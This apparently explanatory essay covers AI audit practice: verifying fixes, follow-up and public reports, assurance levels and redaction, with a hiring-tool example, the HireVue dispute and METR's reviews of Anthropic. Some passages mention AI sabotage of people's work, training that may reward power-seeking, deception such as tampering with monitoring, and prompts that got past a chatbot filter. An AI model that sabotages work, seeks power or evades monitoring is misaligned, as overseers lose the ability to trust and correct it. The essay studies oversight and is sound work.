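The auditor should close this finding as verified, because both sides had accepted the 80% policy as the standard. Demanding a lower z-score after seeing the result would be as unfair as lowering the benchmark for a tool that had failed. But the auditor should record the remaining gap in the entry. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 50 more of them would have reached a recruiter, compared with 120 more in the first test. Management had promised data for comparing men and women with the same qualifications. If that data shows that equally qualified women still advance less often, the auditor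 can open a new finding.

### Side effects

A fix can pass its retest and still make something else worse. The hiring tool could have met the policy by rejecting more men. The share of men it advanced did fall from 40% to 38%, but that fall is small enough to be chance, and it doesn't explain why the tool passed. If the tool had still advanced only 280 women, the ratio would have been 0.74 and the retest would have failed.

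The auditor should also check whether the fix harmed groups that the finding didn't mention. Without the career-break input, the tool may rely more on another input, such as total years of experience, which could disadvantage younger applicants. It may also have become worse at choosing candidates, so the auditor could check what share of its picks recruiters invite to interview. A chatbot filter that blocks questions about poisons might also block a nurse asking about safe doses, and a retest that counts only harmful answers would miss this.

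Measuring a fix's side effects requires test results from before and after it, but outside evaluators of frontier models often have only the later results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that government agencies and independent evaluators mainly tested models with safeguards already in place, possibly because they had little access to earlier versions. A good result could mean either that the safeguards work or that the model never had the dangerous ability. The difference matters if someone later steals the model or bypasses the safeguards. The embedded arrangements of late 2026 may help, because some include unreleased models.

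### Management's word and the auditor's retest

ACCA does not let internal auditors rely on management's statement that it has completed an action. They must obtain suitable evidence and, where relevant, test that the fix works. They must also judge whether the fix has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, since a company can do what it promised and still have the problem.

Managers can wrongly report a repair in good faith. For example, an engineer may remove an input from the main model without knowing that a second model still uses it. The paperwork can also be in order while a problem remains unfixed. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents. But investigators found that it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

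Retesting everything would be expensive, and ACCA describes three ways to organise the follow-up work. Auditors can check each action when its owner reports it complete, which gives the board current information but makes the auditors' workload hard to predict. A follow-up audit at set intervals is easier to plan, but takes a lot of work and leaves the board with older information. Management can also track its own actions, while the auditors tell the board whether they think management's progress reports are accurate and complete. This uses the least audit time and makes clear that fixes are management's job. If the auditors can't vouch for the reports, they will probably have to switch to one of the other methods.

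For AI systems, it seems best to retest every high-rated finding when it falls due and to check a random sample of the rest. A finding that the auditor hasn't checked should stay marked "implemented", however minor. The board can then see how much of the register depends on management's own claims.

### When an update reopens a finding

Verification applies only to the version the auditor tested. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that certifying a system at one point in time fails when the system changes between measurements. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major frontier releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer could release three new models between annual audits.

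They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because the model and the ways of getting round its safeguards both keep changing. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and governance changes slowest. A fix to the board's escalation procedure might safely go a year without another check, but a fix to a filter for dangerous requests probably shouldn't.

A fix can stop working even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI points out that a modern system's performance also depends on its "harness", the surrounding setup that affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A chatbot that passed its retest could fail after the company gave it web access. The register should therefore record the harness as well as the model version, and a major change to either should trigger a new test.

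The problem with the hiring tool could easily return. For example, if the vendor retrained it on recruiters' past decisions, the new version might learn to infer career breaks from the start and end dates of each job, even if nobody restored the old input. In her checklist, Galdon Clavell asks for a version history that includes the training parameters. For systems that keep learning while in use, she also asks whether the company has ways to check that earlier conclusions remain valid.

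Rerunning the closure tests before each release and reopening only the findings whose tests fail is more practical than reopening every finding after every update, which would overload the register. The auditor should keep some test cases secret from the engineers. If the company releases an update without running the test for a high-rated finding, that finding should reopen automatically. A reopened finding should keep its original number and dates, so that a fault that returns three times doesn't look like three separate faults.

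### Follow-up reports

A follow-up report gives readers the state of the register at a particular date. Besides referring to the original audit, as Galdon Clavell requires, it should describe the repair for each finding, the version and data that the auditor tested, the result against the closure criterion, and any side effects. It should also list overdue findings, accepted risks, repairs that only management has confirmed, and important changes to the system since the last audit. The entry for the hiring tool might read:

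> The fix is verified. The company stopped using unbroken employment as an input. Among the next 1,000 men and 1,000 women to apply, the impact ratio was 0.87, up from 0.70 and above the required minimum of 0.80. The remaining gap of 5 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The auditor has not yet compared equally qualified men and women.

The first follow-up report should be timed to the due dates of the most serious findings, with some extra time to collect data. For later reports, Gomez and colleagues describe the usual internal audit schedule of reviewing high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. They suggest quarterly or half-yearly audits after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, to confirm that a fix holds over several cycles before the company changes or deploys the model further.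 Audits this frequent place a heavy burden on the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but provides only limited assurance.

For the hiring tool, a sensible schedule would be one report after the retest, then one each year, and an extra one whenever an update reopens the finding.

### How frontier developers respond in public

Outsiders rarely see a frontier developer's register, so they must look for public signs that the developer acted on a finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026, looks for such signs. It starts with 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and narrows down their findings in several steps.

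| Findings counted | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met predefined criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard. This is fair to the companies because the definitions are their own, but it probably leaves out many ordinary harms, such as bias in hiring. Requiring an identifiable model or developer also excludes some serious work. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute once published anonymised findings on four leading models, which nobody could match to a company's response.

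Of the 179 significant findings, 154 (86%) had no adequate public response. A response counted as adequate only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count. The other 25 findings met this standard, but a documented mitigation is closer to "implemented" than to "verified", because the company may not have shown that it worked.

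The study also looked for policy uptake, which presumably means that public bodies used a finding. It found uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% counts findings without a public response, and some of those faults may have been repaired. A developer might fix a fault and say nothing, or announce a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator whose work prompted it. If the hiring company had repaired its tool, passed the retest and published nothing, its finding would still count as one without a response. Companies sometimes have good reasons for silence, since describing a new safeguard can help people get round it. Several evaluators may also have reported the same fault, leaving the company unsure whom to credit. Findings from August 2026 had been public for less than four months when the study appeared. Brundage and colleagues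 also note that public reporting on third-party audits is inconsistent, so there may be no public record of a fix.

Even so, the figure is not reassuring. Developers like to publicise their safety work, and one that had fixed a serious fault would often benefit from announcing it, so silence is at least weak evidence that nothing was fixed. The researchers find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outsiders' findings in ways that anyone can attribute and verify. Casper also helped to write the proposal for frontier audits by Brundage and colleagues, so he is not neutral about outside evaluation, but the study used public documents that others can check. It covers only published findings, so it can't settle whether publishing a finding leads developers to fix the fault.

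Other flaws never reach the company. Longpre and Appel (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that independent researchers often keep quiet because they lack legal protection and have no established way to distribute what they find. Some tell only one developer, even though other companies' models have the same flaw. The paper proposes a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected. This would get more flaws into companies' registers, but somebody would still have to check the fixes.

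The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms modelled on those industries, covering access, response, fixes, verification and follow-up, could make developers respond more consistently.

Some of this is possible without the power to give orders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must still answer those addressed to the department in writing within 90 days, and the Board publishes whether it considers each recipient's response acceptable. AI evaluators could keep a similar public list showing each finding's status and the date of its last retest. A developer could supply both without describing the safeguard itself.

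## Writing the public report

A public list of findings and retest dates would help outsiders see whether a company is fixing the problems the audit found, but not whether the audit itself was good. Most outsiders can't inspect the system, question the auditor or read the annexes, so they have to judge the audit from its public report.

### What a reader needs

Galdon Clavell's list for the public report covers the system, the method and the improvements, but not the faults. Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller list: the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind them, recommendations and, where confidentiality allows, detailed documentation.

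Like the register of fixes, the report should record the version tested, its main settings and the dates of testing, because a product's name alone does not identify what the auditor examined.

Exclusions matter just as much, because a favourable finding about a developer's main product can be true and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give a reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. A refusal should worry readers most, and Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference if the company can't justify it.

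Readers also need the criteria, because an impact ratio of 0.87 means little to someone who doesn't know that the threshold was 0.80 and that the company set it. They need the methods and the auditor's access too, because "We found no evidence of harm" is reassuring only if the tests could have found some. In one of the paper's example conclusions, the imaginary auditors state in one sentence that they had three weeks, could use the system only through its programming interface, and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Readers can then see that a longer test might have found more.

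Like a follow-up report, the public report should separate verified fixes from those that only management has confirmed, and list the ones still outstanding. It should name whoever chose and paid the auditor. It should also give the date of the next audit and list the changes that would make the conclusions out of date before then.

### Levels of assurance

The level of assurance is how confident the auditor is in their conclusions. It is not a safety rating, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would let readers tell a quick check from a deep investigation.

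| Level | Typical work | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months on one system, with some internal information and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are harder to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
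| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months on one or more systems and on company practices, with internal documents, samples of logs and wider interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
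| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. It suggested that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027.

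Stating a level would make some weak tests easier to recognise. For example, Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's Astra model, less than the few weeks that even AAL-1 normally takes. Transluce's work at OpenAI is harder to classify, because its six weeks fit AAL-1 but its access to safety case documents is closer to AAL-2. In such cases, it would be safer for the auditor to claim the lower level and describe the extra access.

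### What existing reports leave out

*Audit Cards* proposes a checklist of background information that readers need. Auditors could publish this information separately or add it to an existing report. The checklist covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (including how the auditors were chosen and paid), and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditor should justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations.

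The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 against this checklist, with 0 to 2 points per item. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seven reports specified the evaluators' resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these tended to concern the people whose performance was compared with the model's, not the main evaluation team. None explained what would make its results obsolete.

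Thirteen of these reports came from developers, so they unsurprisingly included little about choosing an independent auditor. But the seven from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, all scored zero on integrity too. The scores measure only what a report includes, so a poor evaluation could score well if its report disclosed its weaknesses. Practice has also improved since the sample ended in February 2025. For instance, METR disclosed Anthropic's veto, which is the kind of information missing from the sampled reports.

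Official guidance had much the same gaps. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study, eight called for disclosures about integrity and two about access. *Audit Cards* acknowledges that fuller reporting takes time away from the audit, especially in small organisations. But before the work begins, the auditor knows who is paying and what access the contract allows, so filling these two gaps should take little time.

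The researchers also interviewed ten experts, who said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time or technical knowledge. This is a good reason to put the most important facts on one page at the front.

### Forms of publication

A public version can take at least five forms.

| Form | What the public gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Everything in the internal report | It may reveal personal data, security weaknesses or trade secrets |
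| Redacted report | The internal report with some passages removed | Readers can't judge the gaps unless the auditor explains them |
| Company summary with an attestation | The company's own account, which the auditor confirms is fair | The company chooses what to emphasise |
| Standard summary sheet | The same headings for every audit | There is little room for reasoning or unusual problems |
| Bare certificate | Confirmation that the system passed | Readers don't learn what the auditor tested or how narrowly it passed |

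These forms can be combined. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary with the auditor's attestation, and that outsiders also get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The standard headings make it harder for the company to leave out the scope, and the company's own summary has room to explain the result. The auditor should attest that the company's summary is accurate and that it omits nothing that would change a reasonable reader's view of the conclusions.

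A redacted report is better when experts are likely to dispute the auditor's reasoning, since they can follow at least part of it. A certificate is the quickest to use, which appeals to buyers comparing many products. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer would still need to know which version of the system and which risks the review covered.

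### The precedent of SOC 2 and SOC 3

Accountants already write paired reports of this kind about companies that handle other organisations' data, such as cloud providers. A business that hands its customers' records to a provider remains responsible for protecting them, so it wants evidence that the provider's controls work. The AICPA introduced its Service Organization Control (SOC) reports in 2011 to supply this evidence.

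*Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016) compares SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, both of which can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A SOC 2 report describes the provider's system in detail and includes the accountant's tests and their results, but generally only a restricted group, such as the provider's customers, may use it. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, which describes the system more briefly and omits the tests and results.

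AI auditors could usefully copy two features of this arrangement. The accountant issues both reports, so the public doesn't have to rely on the provider to describe the accountant's conclusions. Customers with a serious interest can also read much more than the general public. The vendor of a hiring tool could give the detailed report to employers that agree to keep it confidential, and publish a shorter one for applicants.

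Leaving out the results would work less well for AI audits than for security audits. Security auditors share a set of criteria, so their conclusion is informative by itself, but the criteria for AI audits vary much more and readers need the figures. For example, a SOC 3-style report on the invented hiring tool might confirm that it met company policy without mentioning the ratio of 0.87 or the remaining gap between men and women.

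The SOC label is also only as reliable as the accountant behind it. The AICPA announces in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a vendor of SOC services. It promises action against any members involved who did not follow professional standards. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the public can comment on a proposed revision of the criteria until 15 January 2027.

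### Two public accounts of the hiring tool

Suppose that the company with the hiring tool publishes its report after the retest. A fair paragraph might read:

> In the first test, the tool advanced 40% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. Company policy requires at least 0.80. The probable cause was the weight the tool gave to unbroken employment, and the company has stopped using this input. Among the next 1,000 men and 1,000 women to apply, the repaired version advanced 38% of men and 33% of women, a ratio of 0.87. The tool now meets the policy, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The auditor has not yet compared equally qualified men and women, or assessed whether the tool complies with the law.

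The company's marketing team might prefer this:

> Auditors examined our AI hiring tool's decisions on 4,000 applicants. The tool's impact ratio was 0.87, which exceeds our fairness benchmark, and the share of women it advances has risen by almost 18%. We accepted the auditors' recommendation.

Every figure in the second paragraph is correct, but the 4,000 applicants include the 2,000 in the test that the tool failed. The rise of "almost 18%" is from 28% to 33%, only 5 percentage points.

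| In the internal record | Fair paragraph | Misleading paragraph | What the omission hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: 40% of men, 28% of women, ratio 0.70 | Included | Omitted | The tool failed, and women it rejected before the repair may have grounds for complaint |
| Probable cause: unbroken employment | Included | Omitted | Other employers don't learn what to check in similar tools |
| Retest: 38% of men, 33% of women, ratio 0.87, z-score 2.3 | Included, with the z-score put into words | Ratio only | Women still advance less often, and chance probably doesn't explain it |
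| Comparison of equally qualified applicants still to come | Included | Omitted | An important question remains open |
| Exact version tested | "The repaired version", with the number elsewhere in the report | "Our AI hiring technology" | The result applies to one version of one tool |
| Decision records and test code | Omitted | Omitted | Outsiders can't repeat the calculations |
| Owner and due date | Omitted | Omitted | Outsiders don't learn who was responsible for the repair, or whether it was late |

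The fair first paragraph also leaves things out, but its last two omissions, the decision records and the owner's name, do not change what a reader would conclude about the tool. The records contain applicants' personal data, and the name matters mostly inside the company. The auditor could attest that the first paragraph is fair, but an auditor who checked only whether each sentence was true would also have to approve the second.

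### The dispute over HireVue's audit

In 2021 critics accused HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments that employers use to screen applicants, of describing a narrow audit too broadly. HireVue had hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, which audited its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates in April and May 2020. Algorithms scored and ranked these candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, and the lowest-ranked were rejected.

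ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) clearly states the audit's limits. ORCAA wrote that its audit of HireVue's algorithms was not comprehensive, and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue built for particular employers. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which fixes the company had made.

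The document improves on many public reports by listing each fix with its status. For example, HireVue had been sending human reviewers videos that had too little content, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate of these referrals differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often, were a key reason. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. But ORCAA does not report what scores those candidates then received, so readers can't tell whether the change helped them.

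HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release on 12 January 2021, quoting ORCAA's main finding that the "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had examined. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in brackets, which made the finding seem to cover everything it sold. In the next sentence HireVue did specify an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case", despite ORCAA's warning that it might not be.

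Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accuses HireVue of misrepresenting a "highly limited" audit and placing it behind a nondisclosure agreement. It adds that the auditor, ORCAA, relied on the company's documents and did not independently analyse its data or test its models.

HireVue rejected the criticism. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the company said it had been transparent because it had published the report and the press release specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that HireVue had been open to a wider audit and had not limited ORCAA's access, but that ORCAA wanted a single use case to keep the discussions concrete. She said they chose one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*,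 HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, also disputed the charge of misrepresentation.

HireVue has a fair point about the scope, since it volunteered for the audit and says the auditor chose to keep it narrow. The word "representative" is much harder to defend, because ORCAA's report was dated four weeks before the press release. An overlap with other assessments doesn't make one assessment representative of them all, particularly when the audit excluded the custom ones. The press release linked to the report, but VentureBeat notes that people had to sign a legal agreement before reading it, which few readers of a press release would do.

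ORCAA made its finding easy to misuse because the most quotable sentence in its report included none of the finding's limits. HireVue would have found it much harder to present the finding as a verdict on all its products if ORCAA had written, "HireVue's documents indicate that its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates meet the four-fifths standard." The report also explained how HireVue calculates impact ratios but did not publish the ratio for any group.

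Brookings contrasts the case with an audit of another hiring company, Pymetrics, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers examined seven models using the company's data and source code, and kept the right to report publicly. Their audit gave readers much better evidence, although even they did not publish bias statistics for the finished models.

O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the HireVue audit. Whatever her reason, an auditor who can't comment on an audit is also unable to correct a client's press release about it. The contract should therefore let the auditor respond publicly if the company misdescribes the audit, and require the company to link to a version of the report that anyone can open.

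## Deciding what to redact and telling readers about it

A public report usually has to leave something out. To tell readers whether the omissions affect the conclusions, the auditor has to consider each passage separately, which is slower than marking whole chapters "confidential".

### Grounds for removing a passage

Nearly every legitimate redaction removes one of four kinds of information. The first is security details that would help someone break into a system or escape its monitoring, such as the address of an unpatched server. The second is dangerous knowledge that people could use to cause harm without access to the company or its systems, such as a model's instructions for making a toxin. The third is personal data, for example about users, applicants or the employees the auditor interviewed. The fourth is trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors lack them, such as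 a developer's training methods.

Redactions to protect trade secrets need the closest scrutiny, because the company that asks for them also benefits from them. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. In most audits, readers lose little when such information is left out, since they don't need to know a model's training budget to judge whether it gives bad medical advice. But an auditor studying how fast a developer is progressing can hardly support their conclusions without these figures.

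A passage should not be redacted merely because it embarrasses the company, contradicts its advertising, might lower its share price or might help someone who is suing it. Sometimes a company has both a good and a bad reason to want the same passage removed. For example, if an engineer wrote to colleagues that a launch was reckless, the company can fairly ask the auditor to protect the engineer's identity, but the report should still include the objection.

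### Working through the report

The auditor should finish the full report before anyone removes anything. Otherwise, the auditor may leave awkward evidence out of the draft to avoid an argument, and no record of it will exist. Once the report is complete, the company marks each passage it wants redacted and gives its reason.

For each marked passage, the auditor asks whether a careful reader would still have good reason to believe the report's conclusions from the remaining text alone. If not, the auditor looks for safer wording, such as a total, a range or a general description, and deletes the evidence only if no such wording works. The table applies this method to an invented audit of a chatbot.

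| Passage in the full report | Ground | Does a conclusion depend on it? | Public wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompts that made the chatbot explain how to produce a toxin | Dangerous knowledge | Only on how often they worked | "A short series of prompts got past the filter in 14 of 20 attempts." |
| The address of a server where any employee can delete the logs | Security | Only on the fact that employees can delete them | "Employees outside the security team could delete some logs." |
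| Training used 4.2 times as much computing power as for the previous model | Trade secret | Yes, because the auditor argues that the old safety tests are out of date | "Between three and six times as much computing power" |
| A named engineer's message calling the launch reckless | Personal data, for the name only | Yes | "A member of the safety staff objected to the launch in writing." |
| The company missed its own deadline for repairing the filter | None | Yes | Unchanged |

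A range should be wide enough to be of little use to a competitor, but it must not hide whether the figure crosses an important threshold. Suppose the developer's policy requires new safety tests whenever computing power more than quadruples. If the actual increase is 4.2 times but the auditor publishes only "between three and six times", readers can't tell that the tests are required. The auditor should add that the increase was above the policy's threshold.

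Removing a number is pointless if readers can work it out from the others. If a report gives a total of 60 incidents and the figures for two of the company's three departments, 25 and 31, anyone can subtract and find that the third had 4. The same problem arises with personal data when a group is so small that colleagues would recognise its members.

The auditor should keep a log with the internal report, recording who asked for each redaction and why, what alternatives they considered, and who made the final decision. The manager responsible for the fault shouldn't make that decision for the company. The public report should mark each deletion so that readers at least know where the gaps are.

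### Writing the redaction summary

A redaction summary is the auditor's public statement of whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. It belongs at the front of the report. For the invented chatbot, it might read:

The developer could ask the auditor to remove confidential information. At its request, the auditor replaced a set of prompts, a server address, a figure for computing power and an employee's name with general descriptions. The conclusion that older safety tests are out of date depends partly on the computing figure, which readers cannot check. No other conclusion depends on the missing details.

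A real summary of redactions can be just as short. METR left some material out of the published version of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the omissions in an online comment: details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He confirmed that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. The list is useful because it shows readers that METR was not hiding, say, a failed test.

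Besides deleted text, readers may be missing evidence that was never in the draft, because a company can also share evidence with the auditor privately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR at first had a significant objection to how little Anthropic had disclosed about whether its training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic then privately shared more results from its scans of those tasks, and METR reduced the objection to a minor one.

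METR told readers why it had done so. It also said that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check of these had largely reassured it. But it did not review whether Anthropic should have put each piece of privately shared information in the report. Few redactions therefore don't mean that nearly all the relevant evidence is public. A good summary should also mention conclusions that rest on private evidence.

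It should also cover changes made after the company commented. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses in a footnote that an earlier version raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the published one. Anthropic had dealt with some of them, and METR had added a few new ones. The footnote shows how much the exchange changed the review, but not which criticisms disappeared. Publishing both versions of a review, as METR (2026) did in the spring, solves this.

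An auditor can publish its questions even when the company won't release its answers. METR did this in the same pilot review, where it had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which the review depended. Readers could then at least judge whether METR had asked the right questions.

### Public and limited-use reports

GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* lets American government auditors issue a public report that leaves out sensitive information together with a "limited use report" that contains it. The limited use report goes only to people legally authorised to receive it or, where the concern is public safety, privacy or security, to those responsible for acting on the recommendations.

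For example, auditors who find weak computer security at an agency could state publicly that the agency had failed to fix known faults, but list the vulnerable machines only in the version for its managers. GAO advises auditors to consider the broad public interest in the programme when deciding what to exclude.

In the public version, the auditors must disclose that they left something out and explain why. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and if necessary revise the text so that readers don't draw the wrong conclusions. The second duty is more demanding because a report can disclose an omission and still mislead. If deleting one paragraph makes a serious failure look minor, the auditors have to rewrite the paragraphs around it.

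Government auditors needn't mention an omission if they didn't need the information to meet the audit's objectives. AI auditors would do better not to copy this exception. It saves some clutter, but readers can't tell whether the auditor cut something trivial or nothing at all, and a one-line statement takes almost no space or effort.

Auditors also have to consider whether someone could obtain a limited-use report through American public records laws, which let people request government documents. If so, they may put only the general points in writing and explain the details orally. This keeps the details secret, but engineers who have only heard about a fault may find it harder to repair.

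METR took a similar approach in early 2026 in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. The redaction summary in the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

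The main difference from the government's system is that METR needed each company's approval to disclose its evidence, whereas GAO's guidance leaves the judgement to the auditors. The approval requirement seems to have done little harm in METR's study.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

It mattered much more in METR's next major study, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". The access also included measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

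Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. He says METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR published its results on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

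The report opens with a redaction summary, where METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the report's most informative evidence. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It promised that this table, or a note in the text, covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

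Readers can still examine the benchmark evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace. METR was able to include unreleased models, whose scores make that argument much harder to defend.

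However, the estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. On the benchmark evidence alone, a sceptic could therefore believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR had other reasons for settling on about two, but the public can't see many of them.

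This is a bigger loss because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A second opinion is much more useful when experts might disagree about the data than when everyone would draw the same conclusion, but the redactions prevent outsiders from giving one. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

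Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. For anyone deciding whether to regulate AI research, the future pace probably matters more than the past one, but much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion about it is missing.

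Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He has a point, since nobody could have made Anthropic open its records to METR, and a company that expected its records to be published would probably have shown METR much less.

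METR's redaction summaries and reviews over 15 months show how unusual the November report was.

| METR's work | What the companies withheld from the public | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | Checklist details, longer reasoning extracts and context about an interim report | None |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Technical details about training, data filtering, model differences and research | Only the estimates and details about differences between models were material |
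| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, March 2026 | Five passages of Anthropic's report | No large influence |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Non-public evidence that the companies did not approve for release | Nothing important, except where METR noted it |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Readers can't check much of the basis for them |

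The most likely explanation is the difference in subject. An auditor can often describe a model's misbehaviour without revealing how the developer trained it. It is much harder to describe the speed of a company's research without revealing its training methods and computing power, which the company wants to hide from competitors.

### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published its review the same day. METR had access to a private version of the report, so it could compare that version with the public one.

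In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in that judgment because its models were scoring so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer showed much improvement.

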